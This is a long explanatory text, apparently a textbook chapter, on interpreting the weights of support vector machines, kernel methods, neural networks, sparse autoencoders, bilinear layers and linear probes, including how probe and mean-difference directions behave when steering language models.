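The support vector machine gives "meeting" a weight of zero, while naive Bayes and logistic regression both give it −2.54. The word is eight times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, but 36 of the 40 legitimate messages that contain it don't contain "free" and already score −1, so lowering their scores would gain nothing. A negative weight would reduce the shortfall of the other 4, which contain both words, but increase the shortfall of 5 spam messages, 3 with both words and 2 with only "meeting". The filter therefore ignores the word and classifies 150 messages correctly instead of 151.

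These weights can be inspected as easily as those of logistic regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, gives support vector machines four out of five for interpretability and describes the linear form as the clearest. The weights also have the same problems as those of logistic regression. If "offer" always accompanied "free", each word would get a weight of 1, and changing a feature's units or adding a suppressor variable can distort the weights.

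The score, however, isn't a probability or a log odds. Messages with "free" score 1 and messages without it score −1, so both groups are equally far from the boundary. Yet 86% of the first group is spam, while only 69% of the second is legitimate. Platt scaling can fix this. Here it gives

log odds = 0.49 + 1.30 × score

But it can't recover the evidence from "meeting". Every message with "free" now gets a probability of 0.857, whereas naive Bayes gives these messages 0.905 if "meeting" is absent and 0.43 if it is present.

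### Kernels

The dual description uses the training examples only through dot products. Boser and colleagues replaced the dot product with other measures of similarity, called kernels, which let the same training method find curved boundaries.

Exclusive-or shows how this works. Let 1 mean that a feature is present and −1 that it is absent, so the category contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but not (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The kernel (1 + x·z)², where x·z is the dot product, gives each point a similarity of 9 to itself and 1 to each of the others. By symmetry, all four points have the same multiplier, a. Each point's score then has the size

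a × (9 + 1 − 1 − 1) = 8a

This must equal 1, so a is 1/8 and all four points are support vectors. The score of a new point z is

⅛ × [(1 + z₁ − z₂)² + (1 − z₁ + z₂)² − (1 + z₁ + z₂)² − (1 − z₁ − z₂)²]

When we multiply out the squares, everything cancels except −z₁z₂. This is the whole rule, and it is positive exactly when one feature is present and the other absent. The rule is easy to read in this form, but it would be hard to guess from four examples with a multiplier of 1/8 each.

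Any polynomial kernel unfolds in this way, but the result is often too long to read. For a filter with 500 words, the squared kernel gives a weight to each word and to each of 124,750 pairs. Cortes and Vapnik trained machines on handwritten digits from the US mail, using images of 256 pixels and one classifier for each digit:

| Degree of polynomial | Size of the unfolded feature space | Average support vectors per classifier | Errors on new digits |
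|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 4 | about 1 billion | 165 | 4.3% |
| 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3% |

The dual description stays short even when the list of weights is too long to write down. The dual description contains no information about which pixels are next to each other. Cortes and Vapnik quote a benchmark study's remark that the classifier would do equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

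A Gaussian kernel measures the similarity of two items as e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between them and γ is a number the user chooses. The similarity is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Written out as a series, it contains products of the features of every degree, so no list of feature weights, however long, can reproduce it. The classifier is a set of stored examples, each of which raises the score of its own category for nearby items, much as in exemplar theories of concepts.

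A reader can still see which stored examples contributed most to a decision, but the score is harder to interpret. With γ = 0.25, a Gaussian machine trained on the four exclusive-or points gives them the same scores as the polynomial one, 1 or −1. But at (5, −5), the polynomial machine's score is 25 and the Gaussian one's is about 0.0008. The Gaussian score is near zero because the point is far from all the training data, but a score near zero can also mean that a point lies on the border between the categories.

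### What the support vectors reveal

In the spam filter with a margin, the 50 misclassified messages each have a multiplier of 1, the largest that C allows. The multipliers of the 60 spam messages that contain "free" add up to only 12, an average of 0.2. So the largest dual parameters belong to spam that looks legitimate and legitimate mail that looks like spam.

The multiplier of a single message also means little on its own, because the 12 can be divided among identical messages in many ways without changing the filter. Cortes and Vapnik point out in a note that the unique decision function can be written as a sum of support vectors in more than one way.

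Large multipliers are useful for finding bad data. Boser and colleagues ranked images of handwritten digits by their multipliers and found meaningless and ambiguous ones near the top. Removing these reduced errors on new images. *Active cleaning of label noise* (2016) reports that about 99% of mislabelled examples became support vectors in experiments on two character-recognition data sets. But correctly labelled examples can also be support vectors. The 40 spam messages without "free" are labelled correctly and have the largest possible multiplier.

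Support vectors can be untypical of their class. In *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) classified samples of colon tissue as normal or cancerous by the activity of their genes. Normal samples usually contain more muscle cells than tumours, which have more skin-like cells. But among the seven support vectors of a machine that used seven genes, the sample with the most muscle was a tumour.

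Guyon and colleagues think this helped the machine avoid using an accidental difference between the samples. The first gene whose description mentioned smooth muscle ranked 41st for the machine, but between 1st and 5th for three methods that rely on all the samples or on averages. This is one gene in one data set, and the team acknowledges that the same reliance on exceptions makes the machine vulnerable to errors in the data.

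The number of support vectors also helps estimate how often the machine will misclassify new examples. If a boundary separates the training data perfectly, removing an example that isn't a support vector doesn't move the boundary, so the machine would have classified that example correctly without training on it. Cortes and Vapnik use this to show that the expected error rate is at most the expected share of training examples that are support vectors. For the individual digit classifiers, this bound was at most 3% and the actual error rate at most 1.5%, even though the training data weren't perfectly separable.

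### Publishing a model can publish its data

A Gaussian-kernel machine needs its support vectors to classify anything, so anyone who publishes a spam filter of this kind also publishes the features of the messages it stores. If the features cover only three words, they reveal little, but if they cover thousands, they could reveal much of what a private message was about. In medicine, the stored examples would be patients' data, including data from unusual patients, who may be the easiest to recognise.

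Keeping a model's parameters secret may not protect its training data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) shows that an attacker can reconstruct training examples by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. One attack recovered recognisable faces from a kernel regression model trained on 500 pictures of celebrities. The results also cover support vector machines.

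Linear machines don't need to store examples, but *Robust Explanations for Private Support Vector Machines* (2021) warns that even their weights can leak private information. The weights are a sum of the support vectors scaled by their multipliers, so someone who knew the weights, the multipliers and all but one of the support vectors could find the last by subtraction. In the two-point example, the weights (0.5, 0.5), the point (1, 1) and the multipliers are enough to work out that the other point is (−1, −1).

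### Ranking the features

Guyon and colleagues wanted a short list of genes for distinguishing cancer from normal tissue. Their method, recursive feature elimination, trains a linear support vector machine, removes the feature with the smallest squared weight, and repeats this on the remaining features until none are left. Features removed later rank higher. The squared weight is a natural measure because removing a feature lowers the penalty on the weights by half that feature's squared weight.

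Retraining matters when features duplicate one another. Suppose the data contain two equally useful measurements, with two copies of the first and three of the second. Each copy of the first might get a weight of 1/4, and each copy of the second 1/6. Picking the two largest weights would select the first measurement twice and miss the second. If we remove one feature at a time and retrain after each removal, the remaining copies take over the removed feature's weight, and the last two features are one copy of each measurement.

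On 31 colon samples held out for testing, a support vector machine using eight genes chosen this way made three errors. One using all 2,000 genes made five, as did one using eight genes chosen by ranking each gene individually. So the method can find small sets of genes that predict well, though the test was small.

A support vector machine is less reliable as a guide to which genes matter in cancer. Guyon and colleagues found that a slight change in the set of features often produced a completely different ranking. They also searched the literature and found a plausible link to colon cancer for each of the top seven genes. One gene came from a parasite, *Trypanosoma brucei*, and they cited evidence that people infected with Trypanosoma resist colon cancer. But the title of the cited work describes an experiment on rats with a different species, *Trypanosoma cruzi*. If a search can find a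 plausible link for this gene, finding one for the others is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

The method also works with kernels. One removes a feature from the similarity calculation, keeps the multipliers fixed, and measures the change in the quantity that training minimises. In a test on exclusive-or with 50 irrelevant features added and 40 training examples, the method picked out the right two features in 28 of 30 trials. The ranking doesn't show how the two features combine, which is what defines exclusive-or.

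### Diagrams, significance tests and rules

Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues (2005) drew nomograms for support vector machines, using logistic regression to turn the distance from the boundary into a probability. As with naive Bayes, a nomogram requires a score that splits into separate terms for the features. The exclusive-or rule, −x₁x₂, doesn't split this way, so a nomogram with one line per feature can't represent it. Khatami and Schultz (2019), in *Open-Box Training of Kernel Support Vector Machines*, describe other ways to visualise a machine, including flat maps of its support vectors and boundary, but a flat map can't preserve all the distances between points in 500 dimensions.

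In brain imaging, a linear support vector machine has a weight for every small block of the image. To test which weights are larger than chance would produce, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the machine and count how often a weight as large appears. *Support vector machine-based classification of schizophrenia patients and healthy controls* used 5,000 such shuffles. In *Analytic estimation of statistical significance maps*, Gaonkar and Davatzikos (2013) derived a formula that approximates the result without the retraining. The resulting map does not show the size of each weight, and a suppressor variable can appear on it as highly significant.

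Rule extraction replaces the machine with if-then rules, for example by training a decision tree on the machine's answers instead of the original labels. The rules may be easy to follow, but they describe the tree, which can disagree with the machine. An exact set of rules can be extremely long even when the weights are simple. For example, the category "at least 8 of 25 features" takes 1,081,575 rules, one for each possible set of eight features.

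### Recent attempts to open up kernels

Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, do systematically what we did by hand for exclusive-or. They expand a support vector machine with a certain kind of polynomial kernel into separate terms. The squared coefficients of these terms add up to the quantity that training penalises, so each term has a share of the total. With six features and powers up to five, there are 46,656 terms, so they group the shares by how many features each term involves.

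On artificial data whose labels depended only on the product of two features, 99.8% of the total came from terms that involve both. On data whose labels came from a weighted sum, such terms still contributed 18.6%, so the shares describe the trained machine and can misrepresent how the labels were produced. The shares also depend on the kernel. Five versions trained on the same two interlocking spirals had accuracies of 97% to 99%, but the share from terms with both features ranged from 70% to 87%. Squaring the coefficients discards their signs, so a large share doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

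*Interpretable Kernels* (2025) rewrites kernel predictions as linear ones with a different penalty, to recover ordinary feature weights. This can't reproduce every kernel machine exactly on new items, since no weighted sum of two features gives exclusive-or. Predictions can also be explained one at a time. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) cites a method for calculating exact Shapley values for machines with Gaussian kernels, though a feature's Shapley value can be quite different for the next item.

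## How do neural networks compare?

A neural network gets a curved boundary by calculating new features from the original ones and adding those up with weights, whereas a kernel machine compares new items with stored examples. The network's units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to the total. A rectified linear unit, for example, outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

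Two such units can solve the attachment problem from earlier. In that example, 60 of the 100 spam messages had either the word "attached" or an attached file but not both, while every legitimate message had both or neither. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the network is

unit 1 = max(0, word − file)

unit 2 = max(0, file − word)

score = −1 + 2 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2

Unit 1 is active if the message mentions an attachment it doesn't have, and unit 2 is active if the message has an attachment it doesn't mention. The score is 1 if either unit is active and −1 otherwise, so the network catches the 60 spam messages and blocks no legitimate mail. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both give the two original features weights of zero.

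The last line of the network is a linear classifier whose features are the two units. Ordinary classification networks of any size end the same way. With two categories, the last layer is usually a logistic regression, fitted at the same time as its features. With more categories, each has its own list of weights, and subtracting one category's list from another's gives the weights for choosing between the two categories. Researchers can also discard the last layer and train naive Bayes or logistic regression on its inputs, as in the earlier comparisons with pretrained image networks.

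The last layer therefore has all the problems of jointly fitted weights, and its inputs are also harder to interpret. An input such as the word "free" has a familiar meaning, but training, rather than a person, determines what a network's units respond to.

The score is also linear only in the units, not in the original features. Adding either the word or the file alone raises the score by 2, but adding both leaves it unchanged. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that networks represent most features as directions that can be added together, while acknowledging that the function from input to output is clearly not linear. Even if the essay is right, someone still has to find the directions and work out what they stand for.

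### Different weights, same outputs

A hidden unit's weights have no fixed meaning because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. All four versions of the attachment network in this table give the same score as one another for any message. The table lists the incoming weight for the word first, then the one for the file.

| | Into unit 1 | Out of unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of unit 2 |
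|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 2 | −1, 1 | 2 |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | 2 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Unit 1 doubled | 2, −2 | 1 | −1, 1 | 2 |
| Unit 2 multiplied by 10 | 1, −1 | 2 | −10, 10 | 0.2 |

In the third row, unit 1 outputs 2 instead of 1 for a message with the word but no file. Its outgoing weight is half as large, so it still adds 2 to the score. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering works for every kind of unit, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling fails for some, such as those with an S-shaped response.

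Someone who ranked the outgoing weights in the last row would think unit 1 was ten times as important as unit 2. The spam filter had the same problem when it recorded capitals as a fraction instead of a percentage. A reader can look up the units for capitals, but a hidden unit's scale is set only by training. Multiplying by the standard deviation works here too, but it requires data as well as weights.

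When we compare two training runs of a neural network, unit 37 in one has no particular connection with unit 37 in the other, because a layer of 500 units has 500! equivalent orders. In a linear classifier, the weight for "free" belongs to that word in every run.

These changes don't make the weights completely arbitrary. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), Rolnick and Kording proved that under certain conditions they are the only ones that preserve a network's output for every possible input. But a filter only has to deal with the inputs that can occur, and quite different networks can agree on those. Here is another network for the attachment problem:

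unit 1 = max(0, word + file)

unit 2 = max(0, word + file − 1)

score = −1 + 2 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2

This network gives all four kinds of message the same scores as the original, but its unit 1 counts how many of the two features are present, and its unit 2 detects when both are present. Neither unit detects a mention of a missing attachment, so someone who inspected this network would find different concepts from someone who inspected the original.

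A unit can also take part in several features. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, note that neurons, and even whole layers, don't always correspond to single interpretable computations. Suppose one unit responds to prize offers and invoices, and another to prize offers and newsletters. With a constant of −1.5 and a weight of 1 on each unit, the last layer gives prize offers a score of 0.5, and invoices and newsletters −0.5. It classifies all three correctly, but neither weight applies to prize offers alone.

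### Lipton, Rudin and 100,000 weights

Linear classifiers are not necessarily easier to understand than neural networks. If a logistic regression filter has a weight for each of 100,000 words, reading one weight per second would take almost 28 hours.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton asks which kind of transparency people mean when they call such a model interpretable. The filter isn't simulatable, because nobody can think through the whole model at once. Lipton argues that a compact neural network may be more simulatable, and the two-unit network above has only nine parameters, including constants. The filter does well on algorithmic transparency, because we can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, though this requires a suitable penalty if words duplicate one another.

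Decomposability, which requires each part to have an intuitive explanation, is less clear. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight directly show a feature's contribution. That is true of its contribution to the score, but Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In a model with 100,000 words, the weights of most words could change in the same way, depending on which of many related words the model includes.

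Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy that networks get from nearly raw data.

The 100,000 weights are useful even though nobody can take them all in. An email with 80 different words uses only 80 of them. If "invoice" has a high weight because of an old fraud campaign, someone can look it up and set it to zero without changing the score of any message that lacks the word. Changing a hidden weight in a network can affect messages that have no word in common. As we saw earlier, some questions that are computationally hard to answer for multilayer networks can also be answered by fast algorithms for linear classifiers. All this is compatible with Lipton's claim, which is only that linear models aren't strictly more interpretable.

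*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes understanding a model's structure from connecting it to knowledge of the subject. The spam filter's structure is a one-line formula, but the formula doesn't help with the much larger job of connecting 100,000 fitted values to what people know about spam.

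Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use inherently interpretable models for such decisions instead of building a second model to explain a complicated one. The second model can't be completely faithful to the original, or the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%. It may also use different features. For example, it could attribute a prediction of rearrest to race when the original used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

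Rudin also denies that interpretability usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but interpretable results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more. In Florida data, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors.

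However, Rudin wouldn't defend the 100,000-word filter either. For data of this kind, Rudin usually measures interpretability by sparsity, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. One model Rudin recommends is a linear classifier that predicts rearrest from five yes-or-no items. Four add a point each, and the fifth, being at least 40 years old on release, subtracts one. A total of 1 point means a 50% risk, and 2 points mean 73.1%, so the log odds of rearrest are the total minus 1.

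Rudin's case for expecting such short models to be accurate relies on the Rashomon effect: if enough models are about equally accurate, at least one is probably simple. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't mean that the simple model's weights describe the world any better.

Lipton's best reply to Rudin is that insisting on a simple model may sometimes do more harm than good. A doctor's distrust of an opaque model might be a bias against new methods, and deferring to it could make patients worse off. Rudin can best respond that the failings of an enormous linear model are a reason to build a smaller one rather than use a neural network. Lipton also warns that explanations produced after the fact can be plausible but misleading.

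The most important question for the spam filter is how much accuracy it would lose by using only a short list of words. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured records, and Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, so we can't assume the loss would be small for email. It would help to adopt Rudin's proposal that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. They would still need to say which of Lipton's senses of "interpretable" they meant.

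### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to keep the network and look for more readable parts inside it. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's outputs, called activations, into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one input. It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of these features. Training reduces the rebuilding error while limiting how many features are active, either by adding a lasso-style penalty or by keeping only the largest features. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

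Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study what such features can represent. In the version with rectified units, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it is a linear classifier trained without labels. They prove that a single feature can exactly match a human concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's members from everything else.

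Requiring several features to be active together can identify more concepts, but not a concept that has non-members lying between its members. For example, if ordinary mail lay between prize offers and chain letters, no such combination could include both kinds of spam and exclude the ordinary mail. Splitting features into finer ones therefore can't always make them match human concepts. These results also assume ideal features, which training may not find.

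An autoencoder also loses information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The modified model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

If the autoencoder describes the inputs to the last layer, we can calculate a weight for each of its features. For example, if a feature adds 0.6 to one unit and 0.8 to another, and the last layer gives these units weights of 2 and −1, the feature's weight is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. This weight is calculated from jointly fitted weights, so it has the same problems they do. The features can also overlap. If one responds to prizes and another to lottery prizes, neither weight alone shows how strongly lottery prizes indicate spam. A new linear classifier trained on the features would have the same problem.

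Bushnaq and colleagues divided up the weights instead of the activations. They wrote the weight matrices of a small 67-million-parameter language model as sums of 38,912 simple pieces. Only about 10,000 of these had a noticeable effect, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token (a word or part of a word). With only the pieces judged important, the model performed about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training.

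A piece counts as unimportant only if it can be removed in any combination with other unimportant pieces without changing the output. Otherwise, two pieces that cancel each other might look useless together even though removing either one alone would change the output. The method trains for this property but doesn't guarantee it. When the team searched hard for the most harmful combination of removals, they found one that drastically changed the model's predictions.

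### Bilinear layers

Researchers can also design a network so that its weights are easier to analyse. Each unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums and applies no other function to the result. One such unit is enough for the attachment problem:

(word − file) × (word − file) = word + file − 2 × word × file

The right-hand side is easy to read. Each feature adds 1, and having both subtracts 2. Doubling one of the sums and halving the other would change the unit's weights but not the expanded formula. Reordering units in a larger layer wouldn't change the formula either. The formula therefore avoids both ambiguities in the earlier table.

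For 500 words, the formula has 124,750 pairs, as many as the squared kernel of a support vector machine. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) summarises these pairs with a few patterns of weights on the inputs. Each pattern contributes the square of its match with the input, times a constant. In the attachment example, the single pattern (1, −1) is enough.

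In a network trained on handwritten digits, the strongest patterns for "5" detected its top stroke, and the next two detected its lower part. The top patterns from different training runs had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Keeping only a few patterns lowered accuracy by 0.01%.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used the expanded form to compare whole networks without data. Their measure equals 1 only if two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. In one test, they trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Their measure detected the change, while comparisons of outputs on ordinary images missed it. They don't think ordinary networks allow a practical measure with the same guarantees.

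Bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than the best standard layers and need more data, according to *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), which proposes a modified layer to close the gap. The approach is still uncommon. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses only three substantive works on interpretability, including the paper by Pearce and colleagues. In deep networks, Pearce and colleagues had to use sparse autoencoders to find meaningful inputs and outputs, which made the analysis depend on data again.

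The weights in the expanded formula are still fitted jointly, so they describe the classifier better than they describe the category. In digit networks trained without added noise, some patterns focused on pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. These weights reveal little about digits, but they exposed a flaw in the network. Pearce and colleagues could make it misclassify images by changing only the edge pixels.

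### Named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the inputs to the last layer are readable because people choose them in advance. They label the training items with concepts such as "promises a prize" or "asks for payment". The model learns to estimate these concepts, then classifies an item from a weighted sum of the estimates.

Rudin describes prototype networks, which are similar but use examples instead of names. To identify a bird, a prototype network compares parts of the photograph with parts of its training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

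A bottleneck can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, note that designers can let extra information bypass the concepts, but this makes the model less interpretable. They instead look for signs that a concept is missing. In their example, someone who thinks the Earth is flat expects that moving towards the North Pole always means moving away from the South Pole. A traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which we can explain only by adding depth as a third concept alongside the two distances.

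They simulated this case 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one. A measure based on how much each internal direction affected the model's predictions distinguished the two worlds, but comparing the directions alone didn't. So a network's activations can help reveal that a concept is missing from the list, but someone still has to work out which one.

The last step of a bottleneck model is an ordinary linear classifier, so it has all the problems of joint fitting. A concept that is more common in spam, such as "is an invoice", can still get a negative weight, just as "delivery" did.

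## What does a linear probe's weight vector say about a neural network?

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts before training. To look for a concept in a network that has already been trained, researchers usually train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier whose features are the network's activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network, and the probe's weights are not part of it. Even so, people often treat the probe's weight vector as the direction in which the network stores the concept.

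### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model distinguishes spam from legitimate mail. We run the 200 training messages through the model and record each message's hidden state, a list of several thousand activations taken from one layer at the last token. We fit a logistic regression that predicts the spam labels from these hidden states, then test it on other messages. The fitted weights, one for each activation, form a direction in the space of hidden states.

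With thousands of weights and only 200 messages, many directions can separate the training messages perfectly, so the one the probe finds depends heavily on the penalty we choose. Hidden states from the same text also resemble each other, so the probe should be tested on texts it wasn't trained on. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, therefore divided the questions in each task into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

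A common score is the share of pairs in which the probe ranks an example with the concept above one without it. Random guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly on average.

### The best detector and the mean difference

A probe's weight vector specifies how to detect the concept from the hidden state. It is easy to confuse with the mean difference, which describes how the hidden state changes when the concept is present. For spam, the mean difference is the average hidden state for spam minus the average for legitimate mail. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the best detector points along (1, 2), because channel 2 cancels noise, while the mean difference points along (1, 0).

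One formula joins these directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

This is the penalised linear discriminant analysis from earlier, which adds λ to every variance. Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. As λ grows from zero, the direction turns from the best detector towards Δμ. The average variance within a class is 0.585 in the two-channel example, and this table sets λ to zero, that average, ten times that average, and a very large number.

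| λ | Weight of channel 2 for each unit on channel 1 | Errors as a detector | Effect on channel 1 of a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.585 | 0.41 | 4.7% | 0.93 |
| 5.85 | 0.05 | 6.6% | 0.999 |
| Very large | 0 | 6.9% | 1 |

The last column matters for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the network's behaviour. If the later layers respond only to channel 1, adding a vector along the best detector has less than half the effect of adding an equally long one along the mean difference, because the best detector points mostly along channel 2.

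Researchers probing a language model usually have fewer examples than the hidden state has dimensions. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, so λ must be above zero.

### Which direction steers best?

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested 14 directions from this family in the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The concepts were whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. Pushing a model harder along a direction changes the intended behaviour more, but also disturbs its other behaviour. They therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, and compared directions at strengths that changed those predictions equally.

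In all six combinations of model and concept, the best detectors had a λ close to the average variance within a class. They ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance shifted the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

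The arithmetic of the two channels explains much of this. Near the best detector, only 25% to 46% of a push's length lay along the mean difference, and the limit on side effects let the push be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. Sadeghi and Becker used such angles and lengths to predict where in the family steering would work best, and they were right in all six cases. The predicted effects were too small for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where other parts of the push also helped. They were also too small in Gemma, whose mean difference has a large component that neither detects nor steers.

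They repeated the comparison at ten layers, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each, they found the range of directions that the data couldn't distinguish from the best detector, and the equivalent range for steering. The steering range was closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60, and in 55 of those the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where pushing along the mean difference made true answers slightly less likely. The 60 results share three models and two sets of texts, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent experiments.

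Exactly which direction steers best is less certain. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker first found that a direction between the best detector and the mean difference steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But they had estimated the directions from the first 120 words of each review and steered after only 24 words and a short added phrase. When they used the same short text for estimating and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

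For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main test, but some did at other layers. Some also beat it when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the hidden state instead of adding to it, though their rotation method favoured the directions in between. So the mean difference is a sensible starting point for steering, but a few values of λ are worth testing.

These results are about directions calculated from the formula, which can differ from a trained probe's weights. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that trained weights can sometimes steer well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory instructions, such as a developer's request for JSON and a user's request for plain text, and trained probes to predict which one it would follow. On four kinds of conflict, the model followed the developer 13% of the time. Adding the average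 of four logistic regression probes, one for each kind, raised this to 53%. The formula's direction with λ close to zero was the best detector on these conflicts, but adding it raised the rate only to 16%.

At one fixed strength, steering with each of the four probes individually achieved between 11% and 26%, while steering with their average achieved 40%, possibly because averaging cancels noise specific to each kind of conflict. The team didn't try steering with the mean difference, so we don't know whether it would have done better. They also had to discard broken outputs. With one probe, the model seemed to obey the developer 28% of the time, but 98% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

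### How reproducible are the directions?

If a probe's direction is a property of the network rather than of the training examples, training on different examples should give much the same direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this on models that can answer a question directly or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. They took the hidden state at each token of the chain and substituted it for the last hidden state of the direct prompt. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained 150 probes to distinguish the two kinds of state, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in two models.

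For each probe they also calculated the mean difference and the pattern, using Haufe and colleagues' conversion from weights to patterns. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B (an angle of about 73°) and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77°).

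The weights also depended more on the training questions than the patterns and the mean differences did. Each probe had five versions, each trained without a different one of the five groups of questions, so any two versions shared three of their four training groups. For the least similar pair of versions, the median cosine between the weights was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns and the mean differences.

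Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore steered the models with averages of hidden states instead of probe weights. For each question, they subtracted half the average failed state from the average recovering state, then rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, higher than with a written chain of thought (69% and 77%). The method can't yet answer new questions, because labeling the states requires the correct answer. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the gain, so a direction shared by all of a task's questions was not enough to solve them. They didn't steer with the probe weights for comparison.

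Mean differences aren't always stable either. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), Said, Oguntade and colleagues studied pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, using four language models. They repeatedly split fifteen topics into two groups, calculated a mean difference from each, and compared the two directions.

| Language | Average cosine between the two directions, lowest to highest model |
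|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 |

In the model with the lowest figure for Yoruba, two samples of about 30 message pairs each gave nearly perpendicular "sentiment directions". A probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of the messages correctly. With so few examples, a probe can do better than chance even when we can't determine the direction of sentiment. We can't tell from the experiment why the results differ between languages, because the models split words into tokens differently in each language and were probably also trained on different amounts of text in each.

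Said and colleagues found that probe weights were less reproducible than mean differences in all 23 comparisons they could make, and clearly so in 17. But reproducibility alone doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. At one layer, the Yoruba directions from different topics had an average cosine of 0.94, but the sentiment direction was almost identical to the one that separates long messages from short ones, with a cosine of 0.997. The team excluded such layers from its results.

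### Concept vectors in image models

Researchers working on image models had already encountered the difference between weights and patterns. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations meant to represent a concept, such as the presence of a ruler in a medical photograph. It is usually the weight vector of a linear support vector machine trained to separate images with the concept from images without it. Researchers conclude that the network is sensitive to the concept if its output rises when the activations move in that direction.

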